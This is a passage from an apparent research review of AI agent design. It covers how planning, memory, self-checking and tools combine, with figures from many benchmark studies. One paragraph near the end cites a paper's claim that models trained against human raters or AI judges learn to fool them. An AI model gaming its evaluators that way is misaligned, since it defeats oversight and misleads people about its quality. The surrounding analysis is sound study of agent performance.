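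This comparison lets the single model change from task to task. An engineer who had to use one model for everything might have chosen Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The mixes beat it by an average of 2.8 points, and more than half of that gain comes from shopping. The gain is worth having, but it is small compared with the gain from upgrading the base model. Moving all four parts from Llama-3-8B to Claude raised the mathematics score by 65 points.

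The way the mixes were chosen may explain why they did not do better. The Shapley values measure how well each model's planning, for example, worked with Llama-3-8B and with the same model's other parts, but not how well one company's planner works with another company's action part. For the robot tasks, Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of Llama-3-8B as the starting model. For reasoning, 92% of the comparisons between pairs of models came out the same way. For reflection, only 58% did, barely more than the 50% expected from chance.

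### The same four upgrades in different models

A later experiment shows how much the interactions can depend on the base model. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *CO-GRAFT*, studied agents that answer questions by searching Wikipedia up to four times. They used two versions of each base model, from before and after reinforcement learning. Within a single attempt, either version could perform each of four functions: writing the reasoning, deciding whether to search or answer, writing the search query, and writing the final answer. This let them upgrade each function separately and test all 16 combinations.

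The table compares the sum of the four separate gains, calculated from their results, with the gain from upgrading all four together. All figures are percentage-point changes in the share of exactly correct answers. Most questions in Natural Questions are about a single fact, while answering those in HotpotQA requires several.

| Base model | Natural Questions: separate gains | Natural Questions: joint gain | HotpotQA: separate gains | HotpotQA: joint gain |
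|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B base | 7.0 | 31.6 | 4.6 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B base | 27.6 | 29.4 | 26.6 | 29.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B base | 28.6 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 25.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B instruct | 34.6 | 19.5 | 17.8 | 12.9 |

In Llama, the upgrades strongly reinforce one another. On Natural Questions, upgrading its reasoning alone raised the score by 0.1 points and upgrading its search decisions alone lowered it by 2.5, but upgrading both raised it by 6.4, which is 8.8 points more than the sum of the separate effects. In the smaller Qwen base model, the effects are close to additive. In the instruct version, already trained to follow instructions, the upgrades overlap. Better reasoning added 11.0 points and better answers added 13.8, but the two together added only 15.9, which is 8.9 points less than their sum.

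Chandradevan and colleagues trace much of the difference to what each model could do before reinforcement learning. The instruct model already gave a properly formatted answer 97% of the time, compared with 66% for Llama. Some of the measured gain came from formatting, because when the researchers marked answers less strictly, the final-answer step's share of the gain in the 7B Qwen model fell from 38% to slightly below zero.

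The synergy in Llama doesn't directly support Herd's claim. One training run improved all four functions together inside one set of weights, so the new reasoning and the new search decisions had adapted to each other. Engineers who improve a memory store and a planning script separately don't get that adaptation automatically.

### Stronger models and longer tasks

All three experiments used models that are weak by current standards, and two limited the agent to about four steps. Nobody appears to have published a test of every combination of parts with a frontier model on tasks that take hours. The closest substitute is a test that adds parts one at a time and then all together.

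In *Beyond the Model*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) changed an agent one part at a time, using two recent open-weight models. They tested it on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a whole program from scratch and can run the original to see how it behaves. They started with mini-SWE-agent, whose only tool is a command line.

| Change to the agent | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
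| Tools for reading, writing and finding files | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Specialised helper agents | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All parts together | +7.37 | +6.21 |

Planning and a library of written procedures also helped a little, while general-purpose helper agents lowered the score. Unlike in Liu's experiment, the version with all the parts scored highest of those tested for both models. But Hu and colleagues didn't test the combinations in between, so a version without context compression might have scored higher still, and nobody can calculate the interactions between pairs. With Qwen, the separate gains from tools and specialised helpers add up to 10.5 points, more than the 7.4 from all parts together, but the full version also included the parts that lowered the score on their own.

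Records of what the agents did suggest how the parts helped. When rebuilding the data-processing program jq, the basic agent ran the original 133 times and passed 25% of the tests, while the full agent ran it 43 times and passed 68%. With another program, the basic agent examined the original too little, running it three times before writing any code, and passed 62% of the tests. The full agent ran it 45 times and passed 75%.

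Context compression, which hurt both models here, can help a lot elsewhere. In *Same Model, Different Harness*, Lewis (2026) gave a coding agent a 20,480-token window. Shortening old tool results as the window filled, and stepping in when the agent got stuck, raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169. Hu and colleagues let the history grow to 350,000 tokens before compressing it, and their agents needed detailed requirements over long stretches of work. The methods also differed, but part of the explanation is probably that compression helps when an agent would otherwise run out of room and hurts when it discards details that would have fitted.

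The value of a more elaborate scaffold also depends on the base model and the task. On a set of bug fixes, Hu and colleagues found that the lead of OpenCode, a full commercial-style scaffold, over mini-SWE-agent narrowed from 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to less than 3 with the strongest, which is the pattern the absorption view predicts. But on ProgramBench, they found that only the latest models consistently did better in OpenCode, apparently because weaker models couldn't use the extra machinery on such a hard task. Planning may follow the first pattern. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an ablation across four open-weight models in which planning improved the accuracy of the weaker ones and mainly saved money with the stronger ones.

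Small differences in any of these experiments should be treated with caution. Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran seven models in three scaffolds and then repeated the runs unchanged. Switching scaffolds changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same scaffold. But some pairings did stand out, with OpenCode 8 to 9 points behind on one model and 14 points ahead on another. An interaction of about 10 points is therefore possible, but a 3-point difference between single runs is very weak evidence of one.

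*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026) tested planning under only one set of conditions and says that a test of all combinations is still necessary. *Toward Evidence-Based Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) proposes running 16 of the 32 combinations of a permission check, helper agents, a planning mode, a to-do list and a compression method. A well-chosen half is enough to estimate every pairwise interaction, provided that interactions among three or more parts are negligible. Liu's results give some reason to doubt that they are. With the 8B model, adding either structured reasoning or reflection to an agent that had only tools lowered the score, but adding both nearly restored it. This result too came from a single run.

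### Which pattern fits best

The upgrade experiments best support the bottleneck view. A better planner did not help in algebra until a better model carried out the plan, and improving Llama's reasoning helped very little until its search decisions improved as well. These are also the clearest cases of synergy, which is expected if bottlenecks and synergy both result from the same complementarity between parts.

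Neither the product rule nor the minimum rule can explain interference, because under both a better part never lowers the score. Interference must have another cause, such as parts that compete for the same limited context or give the base model conflicting instructions. Liu's results suggest that stronger models are less affected by interference, but the losses from compression on ProgramBench show that it still occurs.

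The separate gains roughly add up in some agents, such as the one built on the smaller Qwen base model, but it is not safe to assume that they will. On Natural Questions, adding up the four separate gains would have underestimated the joint gain by a factor of 4.5 for Llama and overestimated it by a factor of almost 1.8 for the instruct version of Qwen. An engineer who has measured each improvement separately still has to build the combined agent to find out how much the improvements help together.

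## Does memory make agents better with experience?

The argument that gains compound depends more on memory than on any other part, because memory carries the results of planning, checking and tool use from one task to the next. Liu's test of every combination of parts couldn't examine this, since its memory stored nothing between questions. GPT-5's score of zero for long-term storage doesn't answer the question either, because agents can keep records outside the base model. Better evidence comes from agents that work through a series of related tasks with memory that lasts from one task to the next.

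### From an event to a line in the context window

A typical memory system writes a record, merges it with older ones, searches for it later and puts what it finds into the context window. The billing repair shows how each step can go wrong.

Suppose the two refund tests fail on Monday because the local database isn't running. If the agent records that these tests are unreliable, it has stored a false lesson. It may then ignore a real failure on Thursday, however well the rest of the memory works. If it records nothing, it may make the same mistake again.

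Merging records can introduce errors into correct ones. For example, an agent might have a note to start the local database before running the refund tests, except when it is working on the payments code. A summary that drops the exception is wrong. *Verifiable Memory* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that offers some protection against this by keeping the old version of any entry it revises and hiding deleted entries instead of erasing them.

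Most systems search by similarity of meaning, which doesn't show whether a record is still true. If the developers later move their tests to a hosted database, the old note and the new one will match the same query about equally well. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (2026) found that accumulating harmless memories had little effect, but that conflicting memories sharply reduced an agent's ability to take in an update. Some conflicts kept the agent from seeing the right record, while others disrupted its use of the record once it had seen it.

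The records that the search returns take up context-window space that the task also needs. Irrelevant records can distract the base model, but a filter that removes them may also remove something the agent needs later. The system in *Verifiable Memory* can restore an event from earlier in the same task, though what it restores may be redundant or misleading.

Even a perfect record in the context window helps only if the base model acts on it. *Know It, Act on It* (2026) gives the example of an agent that remembered a user's pollen allergy but did not consider it when planning a spring outing.

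### Measuring what an agent has learned

An agent that does well on its tenth task may have learned from the first nine, or it may have been good enough from the start. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities by running each system on the same tasks with and without experience carried forward from earlier ones. It has 301 tasks in six domains, each with something to discover that a model couldn't know from training.

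In the database domain, for example, an agent answers 40 questions about a collection of Amazon reviews. The column names are cryptic, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent may run up to 15 queries before answering. A correct answer scores the fraction of the 15 queries left unused, and a wrong answer scores zero.

If $\bar r_{1}$ is the average score with experience, $\bar r_{0}$ the average without it and $r_{\max}$ the highest possible score, the normalised gain is

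$$\hat g = \frac{\bar r_{1} - \bar r_{0}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{0}}$$

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 on the database questions without experience and 0.551 with it. The maximum score is 1, so it gained 0.346 out of a possible 0.795, or about 44% of the available improvement.

Asawa and colleagues compared several forms of memory. The simplest kept the full history of earlier tasks in the context window. In another, the base model maintained a notepad that the scaffold showed it at the next step. Mem0, a widely used memory system, extracted facts automatically and fetched the ten most relevant. ACE kept a playbook of lessons and revised it after each task. Claude Code and Codex kept one long conversation and compacted it as it grew. The table gives the normalised gain, averaged across the six domains.

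| Form of memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 25.4% | 20.1% | 6.2% |
| Notepad | 18.2% | 7.8% | 9.4% |
| Mem0 | | 20.2% | |
| ACE playbook | | 8.6% | |
| Claude Code or Codex | 23.9% | 14.6% | |

The best result came from keeping the full history. Gemini 3 Flash with its full history gained 16.4% for less than $8, while ACE, the most expensive system, cost $63 for a full run.

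Asawa and colleagues conclude that full history beats dedicated memory systems. In final scores with GPT-5.4, it beat Mem0 in four of the six domains, ACE in four and the notepad in all six. Measured by gain, however, Mem0 did as well as full history, and it leads by 22.4% to 18.9% on Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard, whose figures differ slightly from the paper's.

Small differences in gain are unreliable because Asawa and colleagues ran most systems five times with experience but only once without it, and their error margins leave out the uncertainty in that single run. In the bug-fixing domain, GPT-5.4 without experience scored from 8.1 to 10.0 out of 19, depending on the system around it. That range is larger than 10 of the 12 changes measured there.

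### When experience makes an agent worse

In the detailed results, experience lowered the score in 16 of the 72 combinations of system and domain, all of them in the same three domains.

| Domain | Tasks | What earlier tasks reveal | Systems that did worse with experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio monitoring | 90 | Channels whose transmitters are silent at the moment | 0 of 12 |
| Database questions | 40 | Table layout and units | 0 of 12 |
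| Furniture sales forecasts | 12 | Sales in other years and cities | 0 of 12 |
| Bug fixes | 19 | Where the relevant code and tests are | 4 of 12 |
| Poker | 120 | The opponent's fixed habits | 5 of 12 |
| Patient survival | 20 | Which traits predict survival across studies | 7 of 12 |

In the first three domains, earlier tasks supply facts or data that the current task lacks. A radio scan can't detect a transmitter while it is silent, so an agent that remembers the transmitter has a clear advantage. In bug fixing, memory helps less because the agent can find the code again with a few searches. Poker and patient survival require the agent to draw a general conclusion from ambiguous evidence, and a wrong conclusion can be worse than none.

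The largest drop was in poker. Without experience, Claude Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) over 120 hands. With its full history it won 340, but with the notepad it won only 115. The opponent's style changes four times during the game, so notes about one style could mislead the agent against the next, but the scores alone aren't enough to establish that this caused the drop.

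An agent can overreact to one result, as happened in the sales forecasts. After a forecast that scored 0.945, the agent decided it had overestimated sales of a king-size bed frame in New York, and predicted flat sales of about 230 a year. The next score was 0.936. The agent then decided it had underestimated the same product, and predicted growth from 321 to 580 over five years. Each time, it gave the latest result more weight than what it had already seen of long-run demand in the city.

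In the survival domain, an agent failed to use evidence it already had. Its task was to combine a series of clinical studies of a fictional disease and estimate survival for 36 groups of patients. The fifteenth study hadn't measured the traits that defined 28 of those groups, but earlier studies had. The agent concluded that the 28 groups belonged to another dataset and gave them all the same three survival figures. It scored 0.005, compared with an average maximum of 0.162.

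The database domain tests for stale beliefs. Halfway through, a new column appears with updated electronics prices, while the old column remains. An agent that relies on its old notes can run a valid query and get an outdated answer. Asawa and colleagues report that systems often held on to early mistakes even after feedback showed their answers were wrong.

### Longer careers and newer models

The longest sequence in *Continual Learning Bench* has 120 tasks, and an agent can't keep its full history once that history outgrows the context window. The success of keeping the full history on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence about an agent that works for a year. The models tested are also several releases old, and Snorkel AI's leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems in late November 2026.

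*Continual Learning Exam* (October 2026) tested newer models on professional work. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next, where it can reuse files, methods and knowledge of the user's preferences. The models' weights stay fixed, but the agents keep what they have stored between tasks. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of all levels and finishing 23.3% of the tasks.

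An agent with a constant 76% chance of passing each level it reached would do about as well, passing 47% of levels and finishing 25% of the tasks. The two results therefore give no sign that the agent improved as it moved through the levels, though later levels may be harder, which could hide learning. On the same exam, feedback and a second attempt after a failure raised the share of levels passed by a median of 5.3 percentage points across 17 systems. That gain combines learning with the benefit of another try, so it can't be attributed to memory.

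Nobody appears to have published measurements of whether agents in commercial use improve as their memories grow. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) states that current agents can't reliably do so over long deployments, but it mainly proposes a framework.

### Learning from users

Much of what a deployed agent could learn would come from people telling it what it did wrong. *MemoryBench* (Ai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with a language model playing the user. The simulated user comments on an answer, clicks "like" or "dislike", or copies the text. The system stores these reactions and then attempts new tasks from the same collection, which draws on 11 existing datasets of legal, academic and general work in two languages.

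Ai and colleagues compared three dedicated memory systems (A-Mem, Mem0 and MemoryOS) with a simple search over the stored conversations. Most of the main tests used Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model. Memory usually helped, but none of the dedicated systems consistently beat the simple search. On tasks with a short request and a long answer, the model did best with no memory.

Ai and colleagues suggest two reasons. Developers had designed these systems to answer questions about long conversations, and on one such test the systems did beat a basic keyword search. The systems also treat everything they store as a fact. An agent can repeat a fact such as "The user's contract ends in May" when asked, but to use feedback such as "Your last summary left out the court's reasoning", it must work out which future summaries the feedback applies to and what to do differently.

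The dedicated systems were also slow. MemoryOS mostly took more than 17 seconds per case to build its memory, and Mem0 couldn't process the longest inputs in a reasonable time.

Unlike real users, the simulated users could see the reference answers or marking criteria. Real feedback would often be vaguer and sometimes wrong, so it would probably be harder to learn from. However, a stronger base model might make better use of the same comments.

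### When notes are not enough

Some lessons may be impossible to pass on in notes, as Patel argued with the example of the saxophone. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested this by comparing eight ways of updating Qwen3-8B as its tasks changed. Two, ACE and GEPA (which repeatedly rewrites the system prompt), changed only the text the model read. Four retrained all the weights. The other two compressed information into small added components or made temporary changes to the weights.

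The best method depended on what had changed:

- When the model moved from using tools to financial questions and then to biology, GEPA raised its financial score by almost 40%, then lost nearly all of that gain during the biology stage. Only one method, which trained the model on new material while holding it close to its previous behaviour, finished with all three scores at or above their starting levels.
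- When facts in Wikipedia changed from month to month, that same method did badly. Its score on facts that had *not* changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15. GEPA learned the most new facts but also damaged old ones, with a fall from 0.32 to 0.26. Reinforcement learning was the only retraining method that learned new facts without this trade-off.
- When the task was to predict share prices from company reports, where any pattern is weak and shifts from year to year, the rewritten prompts filled up with generic financial advice and did worse on later years. Reinforcement learning also failed, because the reward was too noisy.

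In a fourth setting, an agent carried out chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. Here a playbook of written notes helped, raising the success rate of a larger model, Qwen-32B, on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Retraining helped the 8B model even more, from zero to 40%, but that model learned from a stronger agent's successful attempts, not from its own experience. Both methods failed on nearly all ten-step chains.

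These results suggest that notes are enough for learning procedures in a stable environment, while learning skills in unrelated fields or faint statistical patterns is more likely to require updating the model's weights. They don't show that learning facts that change requires this, because none of the eight methods kept a searchable store of separate, dated records. Such a store is the obvious way to replace one fact without disturbing the others. A stronger model might also write better notes than an 8B model can.

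### Does memory make planning better?

*M-Plan* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose planner consults records of earlier tasks. The store of records starts empty. For each new task, the agent retrieves two past successes and one failure, then writes a list of milestones and advice about likely difficulties before acting. If it makes an invalid move or gets stuck, another model call gives it a hint. After the task, an "optimizer" removes redundant milestones and repeated actions from a success, or extracts a lesson from a failure, before the agent stores the record.

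Liu and colleagues then removed one component at a time on PDDL, a set of planning puzzles, using Qwen3-32B.

| Version of the agent | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| Complete | 52.8% |
| Without cleaning up records after each task | 47.8% |
| Without advice about difficulties | 48.3% |
| Without retrieving past cases | 42.5% |
| Without hints | 41.1% |

Removing retrieval lowered performance by 10.3 percentage points, a clear loss given that repeated runs differed by only about one point. The 5-point loss without the clean-up step is less certain, but it suggests that reflection improves the stored records and that better records improve later work.

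The experiment doesn't show that memory and planning reinforce each other. The part of the agent that takes actions also reads the retrieved successes, so removing memory may have deprived it of useful examples even if the plans were just as good. Liu and colleagues never tested memory without the planner, so nobody can calculate the interaction. The success rates are averages over the whole set of puzzles, so they can't show whether the plans kept improving as memory filled.

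### Training the judgement behind memory

*Verifiable Memory* instead tests whether an agent can get more from the same memory store if its base model manages the store better. At each step, a model chooses whether to add, revise, delete or retrieve an entry, filter or summarise the context window, restore an earlier event, or do nothing. Sun and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train the model only on these choices, while a separate solver carried out the task. One grader scored each memory command, and another judged the evidence and the final state of the memory after the task.

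Qwen2.5-7B's average score on five tests rose from 28.1 without a memory system to 48.0 with this one. All the training used questions from HotpotQA, but scores also rose in simulated households, science experiments and planning puzzles. The system therefore seems to have learned something general about managing information.

The gain was smaller for a better base model. Qwen3-4B, a newer model that started at 44.0, reached 59.9.

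| | Without a memory system | With trained memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.1 | 48.0 | 20.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44.0 | 59.9 | 15.9 |

This comparison changes both the model and the memory, so it can be used to measure their interaction, which is about −4 points. The better model gained less from memory on four of the five tests, so a better base model and better memory partly substituted for each other here. Both models are small, and the result may not hold for much stronger ones.

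Sun and colleagues emptied the memory after every task, so their result is only about how an agent handles information within a task. They did not test whether an agent improves over weeks of work.

### Storage, search or judgement?

Storage and search do not appear to be the main limits on learning. If they were, an agent with its full history in the context window should learn very well, because no writing step can omit a fact and no search can miss one. Yet the best system in *Continual Learning Bench* closed only a quarter of the gap to a perfect score. Some of the remaining gap could not be closed, because a perfect score on the database questions would require answering all of them without a single query, and Asawa and colleagues give no human score for comparison. But the reversals over the bed frame and the identical survival figures were mistakes of interpretation, which a larger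 store would not have prevented.

The clearest evidence that judgement can be improved without changing the memory store comes from a control in *Verifiable Memory*. Sun and colleagues trained a second version with the same commands and starting point, but without the graders' feedback on how well it managed memory. It averaged 41.8, compared with 48.0 for the full version. Better choices about what to keep, fetch and discard therefore added about 6 points.

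A generally stronger model doesn't necessarily have this judgement. In *Continual Learning Bench*, Claude Opus 4.7 gained less from full history than the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than Gemini 3 Flash. Devoto and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 rarely used its memory commands, which is consistent with this. Managing memory seems to be a specific skill that developers have to train, so if engineers improve only the memory store, the base model often won't be able to take advantage of it.

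Search still matters, as M-Plan's 10-point loss shows, but *MemoryBench* found no consistent benefit from more elaborate search. Storage will probably matter more in long deployments, where the full history can't fit and every system has to discard some of it.

The argument about compounding depends as much on how scores rise over time as on how much they rise. In the sales forecasts, the best system's score rose until the third of 12 forecasts and then levelled off. In radio monitoring, the score rose steadily as the agent filled in its map of the channels, but there were only 13 channels to find. Memory clearly helped in both cases. Compounding would also require that learning about one set of channels or one furniture shop make an agent faster at learning about the next, which neither test measured.

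## What planning, checking and tools each add

An agent can only carry forward in memory what it has managed to do, and that depends on its planning, checking and tools. Experiments that isolate these parts show what each one adds and which of the others it depends on.

### Planning as six separate functions

In one set of tests, language models planned routes between rooms that had no connecting door, although they identified the same steps as impossible when researchers asked about them separately. *A brain-inspired agentic architecture to improve planning with LLMs* (Nature Communications, 2025) reports the same pattern more generally, saying that models can often perform each function involved in planning on its own but struggle to coordinate them.

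The paper's remedy is the Modular Agentic Planner. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, give its design and detailed scores. It uses GPT-4 in six roles, each with its own instructions and usually two or three worked examples:

- The task decomposer sets an intermediate goal.
- The actor proposes two possible moves.
- The monitor checks them against the rules and sends illegal ones back with an explanation.
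- The predictor works out the position that each move would lead to.
- The evaluator estimates how many moves would then remain.
- The orchestrator decides whether the agent has reached its current goal.

Program code calls these roles in a fixed order and searches two moves ahead before choosing a move. Most of the roles have a rough counterpart in the prefrontal cortex. The monitor, for example, resembles the anterior cingulate cortex, which helps people notice conflicts.

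One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Mondal and colleagues rewrote the puzzle as numbers in three lists so that GPT-4 couldn't rely on solutions it had seen in training.

| Method | Three-disk puzzles solved | Four-disk puzzles solved | Illegal moves (three disks) |
|---|---|---|---|
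| GPT-4, instructions only | 11% | 2% | 30% |
| GPT-4, two worked examples | 46% | 1% | 12% |
| GPT-4, examples with written reasoning | 42% | 5% | 22% |
| Debate between copies of GPT-4 | 25% | 1% | 24% |
| Tree of thoughts (search over partial plans) | 6% | 0% | 14% |
| Modular planner | 74% | 24% | 0% |
| Modular planner without the task decomposer | 50% | | 0% |
| Modular planner without search | 32% | | 0% |
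| Modular planner without the monitor | 27% | | 31% |

The planner made about 43 model calls per puzzle, far more than a single prompt uses. But debate and tree of thoughts also use many calls, and both did worse than one prompt with two examples. Some of the gain came from human knowledge, because the task decomposer's instructions included a known strategy for the puzzle. When Mondal and colleagues gave GPT-4 the same strategy along with written reasoning, its score rose from 42% to 50%, well short of the planner's 74%.

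The planner also did better than the best baseline on most of the other tasks. It solved 24% of delivery problems, compared with 17% for the best baseline, and 27% of disguised block-stacking puzzles, compared with 11%. It scored 88% against 85% on everyday questions that need several steps of reasoning, such as whether Aristotle owned a laptop. It did slightly worse at finding a new route after the rewards in a maze had changed (48% against 54%).

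Planning depended on checking here. Without the monitor, nearly a third of the moves were illegal, so the agent was comparing positions it could not legally reach. It then solved fewer puzzles than GPT-4 did with two examples and no planning components. That dependence may help explain why planning had a slightly negative Shapley value in Liu's experiment, where it was only a block of instructions.

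Removing the monitor did the most damage in the ablation, but six failed puzzles suggest that other parts should be improved first. The actor and the evaluator made mistakes in all six and the task decomposer in two, while the monitor made none, so improving the monitor would not have helped on those puzzles. The list of failures is more useful than the ablation for deciding what to improve next.

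### Better parts with the same coordination

Suppose a model proposes an illegal move a fraction $e$ of the time. It recognises a fraction $d$ of illegal moves when it checks, but it checks only a fraction $c$ of its moves. If it replaces every illegal move that it catches with a legal one, the share of illegal moves that remain is

$$e(1 - cd)$$

Suppose 30% of the moves an agent proposes are illegal ($e = 0.3$), and it checks 20% of its moves ($c = 0.2$) and recognizes 90% of the illegal ones it checks ($d = 0.9$). A five-move plan then has a 24% chance of containing no illegal moves. Perfect recognition alone would raise this to only 25%. Checking every move, with recognition still at 90%, would raise it to 86%, and perfect recognition would then add another 14 percentage points.

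If an agent's parts improve but the coordination between them doesn't, the agent can score very well on tests of each function and yet barely improve on whole tasks. Better coordination would then be one of the "unblockings" that Herd described.

In the Modular Agentic Planner, code coordinates the parts and calls the monitor on every move, whether or not GPT-4 would have checked on its own. Mondal and colleagues also did some of the coordination themselves by choosing which roles to use for each task. They left out the search where it needed too much computation and the task decomposer where the planner already did well. Reinforcement learning may teach newer models when to check their own work, but we can't tell from the GPT-4 results how much of the coordination problem remains in such models.

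### Can a model correct itself?

The 2023 evidence on self-correction was discouraging. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer a question, review the answer and answer again. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, two rounds of review lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 95.5% to 89.0%. On a test of common sense, one round lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 38.1%.

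Earlier papers had reported large gains because their programs used the answer key to stop the revision loop as soon as the model's answer was correct. With that help, GPT-4 reached 97.5% on GSM8K. The key prevented the model from changing a correct answer but gave it no information about how to fix a mistake.

Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $r$ the chance that a review repairs a wrong answer, and $s$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The review changes accuracy by

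$$(1-a)\,r - a\,s$$

so it helps only if $r/s$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. For a model that starts at 95.5%, $r$ has to be more than 21 times as large as $s$. A better base model has fewer wrong answers to repair and more right ones to lose, so its reviews have to be much more reliable just to break even.

Huang and colleagues also found two ways an experiment can make self-correction look better than it is. The first is to start with a poor prompt. An earlier paper had reported that self-correction raised the score on a writing task from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirements into the first prompt, the model scored 82% without self-correction and 75% with it. The second is to compare self-correction with a method that generates fewer answers. On GSM8K, a debate between copies of a model scored 83.0% using nine answers, while a simple majority vote over nine answers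 scored 88.2%.

Newer models do better at some self-correction tasks. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, tested five models without outside feedback. The table compares two tasks: finding true-or-false values that satisfy a logical formula, and answering expert-level questions from Humanity's Last Exam in multiple-choice form. Each figure is a percentage of all the questions.

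| Model | Logical formulas: repaired | Logical formulas: spoiled | Expert questions: repaired | Expert questions: spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 32.5 | 2.1 | 9.0 | 6.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 14.5 | 0.4 | 15.0 | 8.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 22.6 | 0.4 | 15.5 | 8.5 |
| Gemini Pro (3 for formulas, 2.5 for questions) | 3.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 | 9.3 |

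Finding values that satisfy a long formula is hard, but checking them only requires reading the formula one clause at a time. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes the same difference for reasoning in general, noting that writing a solution requires finding a whole chain of steps that fit together, while checking one requires only testing each step. A model can therefore gain from checking its own work even though the check adds no new information. On the expert questions, a model that doesn't know the answer has little to check against, and each of the five models changed right answers to wrong ones more than half as often as it changed wrong answers to right ones.

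Stav and colleagues compared each reviewed answer with a single first answer, so part of the gain may come from having a second attempt. In their results, review also did harm in the word game Codenames, where Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell from 0.99 to 0.89.

### What reasoning models do after they have an answer

Reasoning models often keep working after they reach an answer, which can look like careful self-checking. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 attempts at mathematics problems from each of eight such models. They marked each point where a model produced a possible answer and counted everything after the first such answer as reflection.

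More than 90% of these reflections left the answer unchanged, and in most cases fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The reflections used 17% to 48% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) found even less benefit in DeepSeek-R1, whose checks after answering corrected only five failed answers, all of which had failed because of formatting errors.

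These figures understate the value of checking, because a model can also catch mistakes on the way to its first answer, and Kang and colleagues counted that as ordinary reasoning. A second experiment suggests that much of the benefit appears in the first answer. They trained two small models on worked solutions that stopped after either the first or the sixth possible answer, using the same number of tokens each time. The longer solutions, which included examples of checking, raised final accuracy by about 4 points. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of the gain, and better corrections afterwards for 0.3 points.

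Noticing a mistake and fixing it also seem to be fairly separate skills. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) found that, on harder GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its wrong answers as wrong but fixed only 27% when asked to check its work. Claude 3 Haiku recognised 10% and fixed 29%, presumably by solving some problems again without locating the mistake. Li argues that stronger models correct a smaller share of their mistakes because those mistakes are deeper, but the strongest model made only 30 mistakes and fixed five, too few to establish this. Li also tested only wrong answers, so the results don't show how many right answers the same reviews would have made wrong.

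According to *$V_1$* (2026), a model may judge its own answers more reliably by comparing two of them than by scoring each one.

### Checks against rules and results

In *EvoMem*, Fan, Yan and Mortazavi (2025) compared self-criticism with a more explicit way of checking plans for trips, meetings and calendars. They began with a single agent running on Gemini 1.5 Pro and added parts one at a time. Letting the agent reflect on its own plans gave mixed results. They then added a step that listed the constraints in the request, such as a wedding on a fixed date, and a verifier that tested each plan against the list and named any violations. This improved all three kinds of planning. Keeping the list in view on every attempt helped further, as did keeping a record of the failed plans.

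| Base model | Trips | Calendars | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35% → 54% | 49% → 63% | 38% → 48% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 39% → 49% | 57% → 61% | 46% → 50% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 25% → 39% | 46% → 67% | 37% → 34% |

EvoMem's verifier is the same language model that writes the plans, and it receives no information beyond the request. Self-reflection had access to the same facts but didn't help consistently. The verifier seems to do better because it has a definite list to check, which replaces a vague question ("Is this plan good?") with several easy ones. However, Fan and colleagues added the constraint list and the verifier together, so how much each contributed is unknown. GPT-4.1-mini's score for meetings fell, so even an explicit check doesn't always help. One possible cause is that a weak model misreads the constraints, since a wrong list would lead the verifier to reject good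 plans.

Running a program's tests or submitting a proof to a proof checker provides a stronger check, because the result doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) sets three conditions for a good checker. Its verdicts should be accurate, checking an answer should take much less work than producing one, and a model trained against the checker should be unable to learn to fool it. The paper argues that such checkers exist only for formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games. It says that models trained against human raters or language-model judges eventually learn to fool them.

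The quality of the checker also determines how much an agent gains from making more attempts. Suppose it makes $N$ attempts and keeps the one that its checker scores highest. If quality and score both follow normal distributions, with correlation $\rho$ between them, the expected gain over a single attempt is

$$\rho \, E_N$$

where $E_N$ is the expected quality of the best of $N$ attempts, measured in standard deviations above the average. $E_N$ is about 1.54 for ten attempts and 2.51 for a hundred. With $\rho = 0.5$, going from ten attempts to a hundred adds 0.48 standard deviations, and with a perfect checker it adds 0.97.

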